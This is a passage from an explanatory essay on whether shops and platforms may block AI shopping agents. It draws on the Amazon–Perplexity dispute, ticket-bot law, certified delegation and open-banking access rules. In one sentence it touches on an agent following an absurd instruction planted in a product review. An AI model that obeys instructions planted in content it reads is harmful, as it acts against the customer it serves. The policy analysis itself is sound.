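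Protecting advertising may also be a fair reason to refuse an agent. The News/Media Alliance argues that publishers need registration and paywalls to ensure that their visitors are people, not bots, because subscriptions and adverts pay for their journalism. A publisher may earn nothing when an agent reads and summarises a free article, whereas a shop still earns its margin or commission when an agent buys a kettle. This argument is therefore stronger for a newspaper than for a shop. However, *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that some shopping sites may not survive if customers shop through AI companies' products.

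Keeping comparison tools out can also raise the prices customers pay, even when a site presents the refusal as customer protection. The EFF cites an estimate that restrictions on airfare comparison cost American travellers $7.3 billion a year, with some fares more than 20% higher. However, the figure comes from a brief supporting Perplexity, and airlines differ from general shops.

### Delivery apps and restaurants

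Amazon compared Comet to a food delivery app before it made the same comparison with Muse. It said such services should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions whether or not to participate".

Restaurants have good reasons to want a say in whether delivery apps list them, since an app may show an old menu or deliver the food cold, and the diner may blame the restaurant. Some apps used to list restaurants without asking. A California law that took effect in 2021 requires a delivery platform to have an agreement with a restaurant before taking orders for it. The example supports Amazon's view of what the rule should be, but California needed legislation to create that rule, which suggests that it wasn't an obvious part of ordinary business.

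An agent that buys a kettle differs from a delivery app because the customer uses her own account and card, and the shop still packs and delivers the kettle. Using the agent is more like sending a friend to collect a meal from a restaurant, and nobody expects the friend to sign a contract. Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" was much closer to a delivery app because Perplexity placed the orders through its own accounts. An agent also becomes more like a delivery app if its maker takes a commission from shops or promotes some of them over others.

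Amazon's own "Buy for Me" tool buys from other shops' websites for Amazon customers, which makes it harder for Amazon to rely on the comparison. Perplexity alleges that the tool listed independent retailers' products without their knowledge, including some of Perplexity's own merchandise. Amazon says brands can opt out, but that requires the retailer to act, while California's delivery law requires the platform to get agreement first. This inconsistency gives reason to doubt how firmly Amazon holds the principle, though the principle could still be right.

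### Four test cases

The two arguments can be tested on other kinds of help that a customer might use:

| Case | How well the customer's argument applies | How well the platform's argument applies |
|---|---|---|
| Screen reader | Fully | Hardly at all |
| Human assistant with her password | Well, for tasks she has asked for | Better for services sold per person |
| Shopping agent in the cloud | Well, if it stays within her request | Well, on stored passwords and errors at scale |
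| Ticket-buying bot | Only within the limits that apply to her | Very well, where it takes more than its share |

If owning a site were enough to justify refusing a user's software, a shop could ban screen readers, which run on other people's sites and may skip the pictures in adverts. The EFF warns that Amazon's reading of the CFAA would have let sites forbid screen readers and password managers. Few people would accept such a ban, and disability law in the United States and the EU would often prevent it. Amazon can reply that a screen reader's maker doesn't offer to shop for anyone. That reply is reasonable, but it depends on the agent's maker being a separate business rather than on Amazon's ownership of its servers.

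If a busy customer gave a human assistant her password and asked him to order a kettle, most people would see nothing wrong with it. The ACLU's brief quotes an earlier Ninth Circuit warning against making criminals of friends and relatives who share passwords. If the shop has no good reason to refuse the assistant, it needs to explain why software is different. It could reply that the assistant would notice an absurd instruction in a review, and that the customer could sue him if he stole from her. He also works for only one customer or a few. The customer's argument for sharing her password is weaker for a service priced per person, such as a film subscription, because sharing lets someone else watch without paying.

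A cloud shopping agent signs in from its provider's servers, often with a password that the provider stores. A break-in at the provider could expose thousands of accounts at once, so the shop has a concrete reason to object. But the shop could issue scoped tokens so that the provider wouldn't need passwords. If it declines, it is partly responsible for the risk it complains about. The shop can fairly insist on knowing which provider is signing in, but once it knows, it has less reason to refuse a provider that stores no passwords and fixes its errors.

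Platforms have the strongest argument for refusing ticket-buying bots, and the US Congress has legislated on them. The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 makes it illegal to get around a security measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or the order of its queue. It also covers people who sell tickets obtained this way if they took part in the violation or should have known about it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can enforce it. In its first cases, in 2021, the FTC accused three New York brokers of using software, false names and hundreds of credit cards to buy more than 150,000 tickets. The brokers accepted penalties of about $31 million, although the FTC suspended all but $3.7 million because they couldn't pay.

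The Act doesn't ban automated buying in itself. A fan's agent that waits in the queue and buys two tickets may comply with it, but if the queue includes a puzzle meant to keep programs out, an agent that solves it may be circumventing a security measure. A broker can also break the Act without automation, by using fifty accounts by hand to evade a four-ticket limit.

Ticket sales also show a gap in the customer's argument. Each fan may be entitled to send an agent, but if a million agents reload the page every second, anyone buying by hand has little chance. The harm comes from the number of agents, since one alone would be harmless. A seller could reasonably refuse all agents for that sale, or allocate the tickets by lottery so that speed doesn't matter. A shop selling a kettle it has in stock needs neither measure.

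### Identification, equal treatment and a duty to provide an API

Lawmakers have several options between letting platforms block any agent and making them admit every one. They could require agents to identify themselves. Pattison and colleagues want agents to disclose their purpose and whom they act for, and platforms to disclose how they treat agents. PPC Land reports that Amazon already requires agents to identify themselves as automated systems, under a policy in force since 4 March 2026.

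Signed requests could make identification reliable, but they would also make it easier to block agents. Perplexity argues that Amazon wanted Comet to identify itself so that Amazon could block it. A shop could also show identified agents higher prices or slower pages. A law that required identification without limiting the grounds for refusal would strengthen the platform's position and give customers nothing in return.

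An equal-treatment rule would limit a platform's power to refuse agents. If Amazon let its own assistant or a partner's agent place orders, it would have to admit rival agents that met the same standards. A shop could still exclude all agents, including its own. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because Amazon's assistant can use the company's internal records without operating a browser. A rival with equal access to the website might still get slower, less complete information.

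Lawmakers could instead let a platform ban screen agents if it offers an API for the same tasks. The customer would give the agent a scoped token instead of exposing her whole account, and the platform would know which agent placed each order. But this works only if the API is good enough. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, agents did worse with incomplete commands than with the screen, and a shop that wanted to discourage comparison shopping could leave prices out of its API. Lawmakers would therefore need to specify what the API must cover and how well it must work.

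Zhang and Xu combine several of these ideas in a scheme they call certified delegation. They compare it with two simpler rules in an economic model in which a user, an agent's maker and a platform each invest before knowing how the gains will be divided. Under the first rule, the platform can always refuse the agent, so it can wait until the maker has adapted the agent to its site and then demand most of the benefit. The maker expects this and invests too little. Under the second rule, the user can always insist on using her agent. The maker then invests more, but it spends too little on safety because other people bear part of the harm the agent causes.

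Under certified delegation, the platform must admit any agent that meets verifiable standards, such as clear authorisation, traffic limits and auditable records, but may refuse others. This does better than either simpler rule in Zhang and Xu's simulations, though they chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and didn't estimate them from a real dispute. They also find that the best rule depends on the service. Platform control is more attractive for a social network than for many shops, because an agent that reads one user's messages on a social network also reads her friends'. Certification could favour large developers that can afford the audits, and someone other than the platform would have to decide which agents pass.

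### What happened when banks had to share access

Banks faced the same dispute years earlier. Companies that made budgeting apps asked customers for their banking passwords, and their software logged in as the customers and copied their transactions from the screen. Banks objected to the security risk, and the companies replied that the money and the records belonged to the customer.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, requires banks to let an authorised company read a customer's payment account or start a payment from it if the customer consents. The company does not need a contract with the bank. Under detailed access rules that took effect in September 2019, the company must identify itself to the bank with a certificate, and the bank can either provide an API or let identified companies use its customer website. An API must work as reliably as the bank's own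 website. Unless a regulator grants an exemption, the bank must also let companies use the website when the API fails.

The bank can refuse access only for "objectively justified and duly evidenced reasons" connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to its regulator. If an unauthorised payment goes through such a company, the bank normally refunds the customer, then recovers the money from the company if the company was at fault. These rules address much of the platform's argument about fraud, because the customer doesn't have to work out who caused the loss and the bank doesn't have to pay for another company's mistakes.

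The European Commission's 2023 review found that the rules had helped new services grow but that the quality of banks' APIs varied. Companies using the APIs complained of obstacles such as unnecessary extra checks, and banks complained that they had to build the interfaces but could not charge for basic access. The Commission proposed requiring dedicated interfaces in most cases, listing forbidden obstacles and giving customers a page where they could see and withdraw permissions. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on a new regulation in November 2025. Its main rules apply only after a long transition, so the older system still governed access in late 2026.

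In the United States, Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, entitles consumers to their financial records, and the Act's definition of a consumer includes an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for one. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau didn't issue detailed rules for this right until October 2024. Banks would have to provide the data free through a developer interface that apps couldn't access with the customer's own password. An app could use the data only as reasonably needed to provide the service the customer had requested, and it would have to renew her permission every year. Unlike the EU's rules, the US rules didn't require banks to carry out payments that an app started.

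Banks sued immediately, and in 2025 the Bureau began to reconsider the rule. It asked who should count as a consumer's "representative" and whether banks should be able to charge for access. In October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the Bureau from enforcing the rule until it had finished reconsidering it, so the first compliance date, 1 April 2026, could not be enforced. Without an enforceable rule, access depends largely on private contracts. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had already negotiated fees with several of the companies that collect data for apps.

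The American experience suggests that a right to delegate may have little practical effect until someone decides who counts as a delegate, what access costs and when a platform may refuse. The EU settled most of these questions but still had trouble with poor interfaces. Its fallback rule would be especially useful for shopping agents, because a shop would have to keep its API working if it wanted to end screen access.

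Banking is also an easier case than shopping. Banks already have regulators, and their payment accounts are similar, while a kettle shop and an airline need different API commands. Companies that use European banks' APIs need authorisation or registration, but no regulator licenses shopping agents. The American rule exempted banks with assets of $850 million or less. A rule for online shops would probably need to exempt small shops too, or they would have to build and maintain an API for the few customers who send agents.
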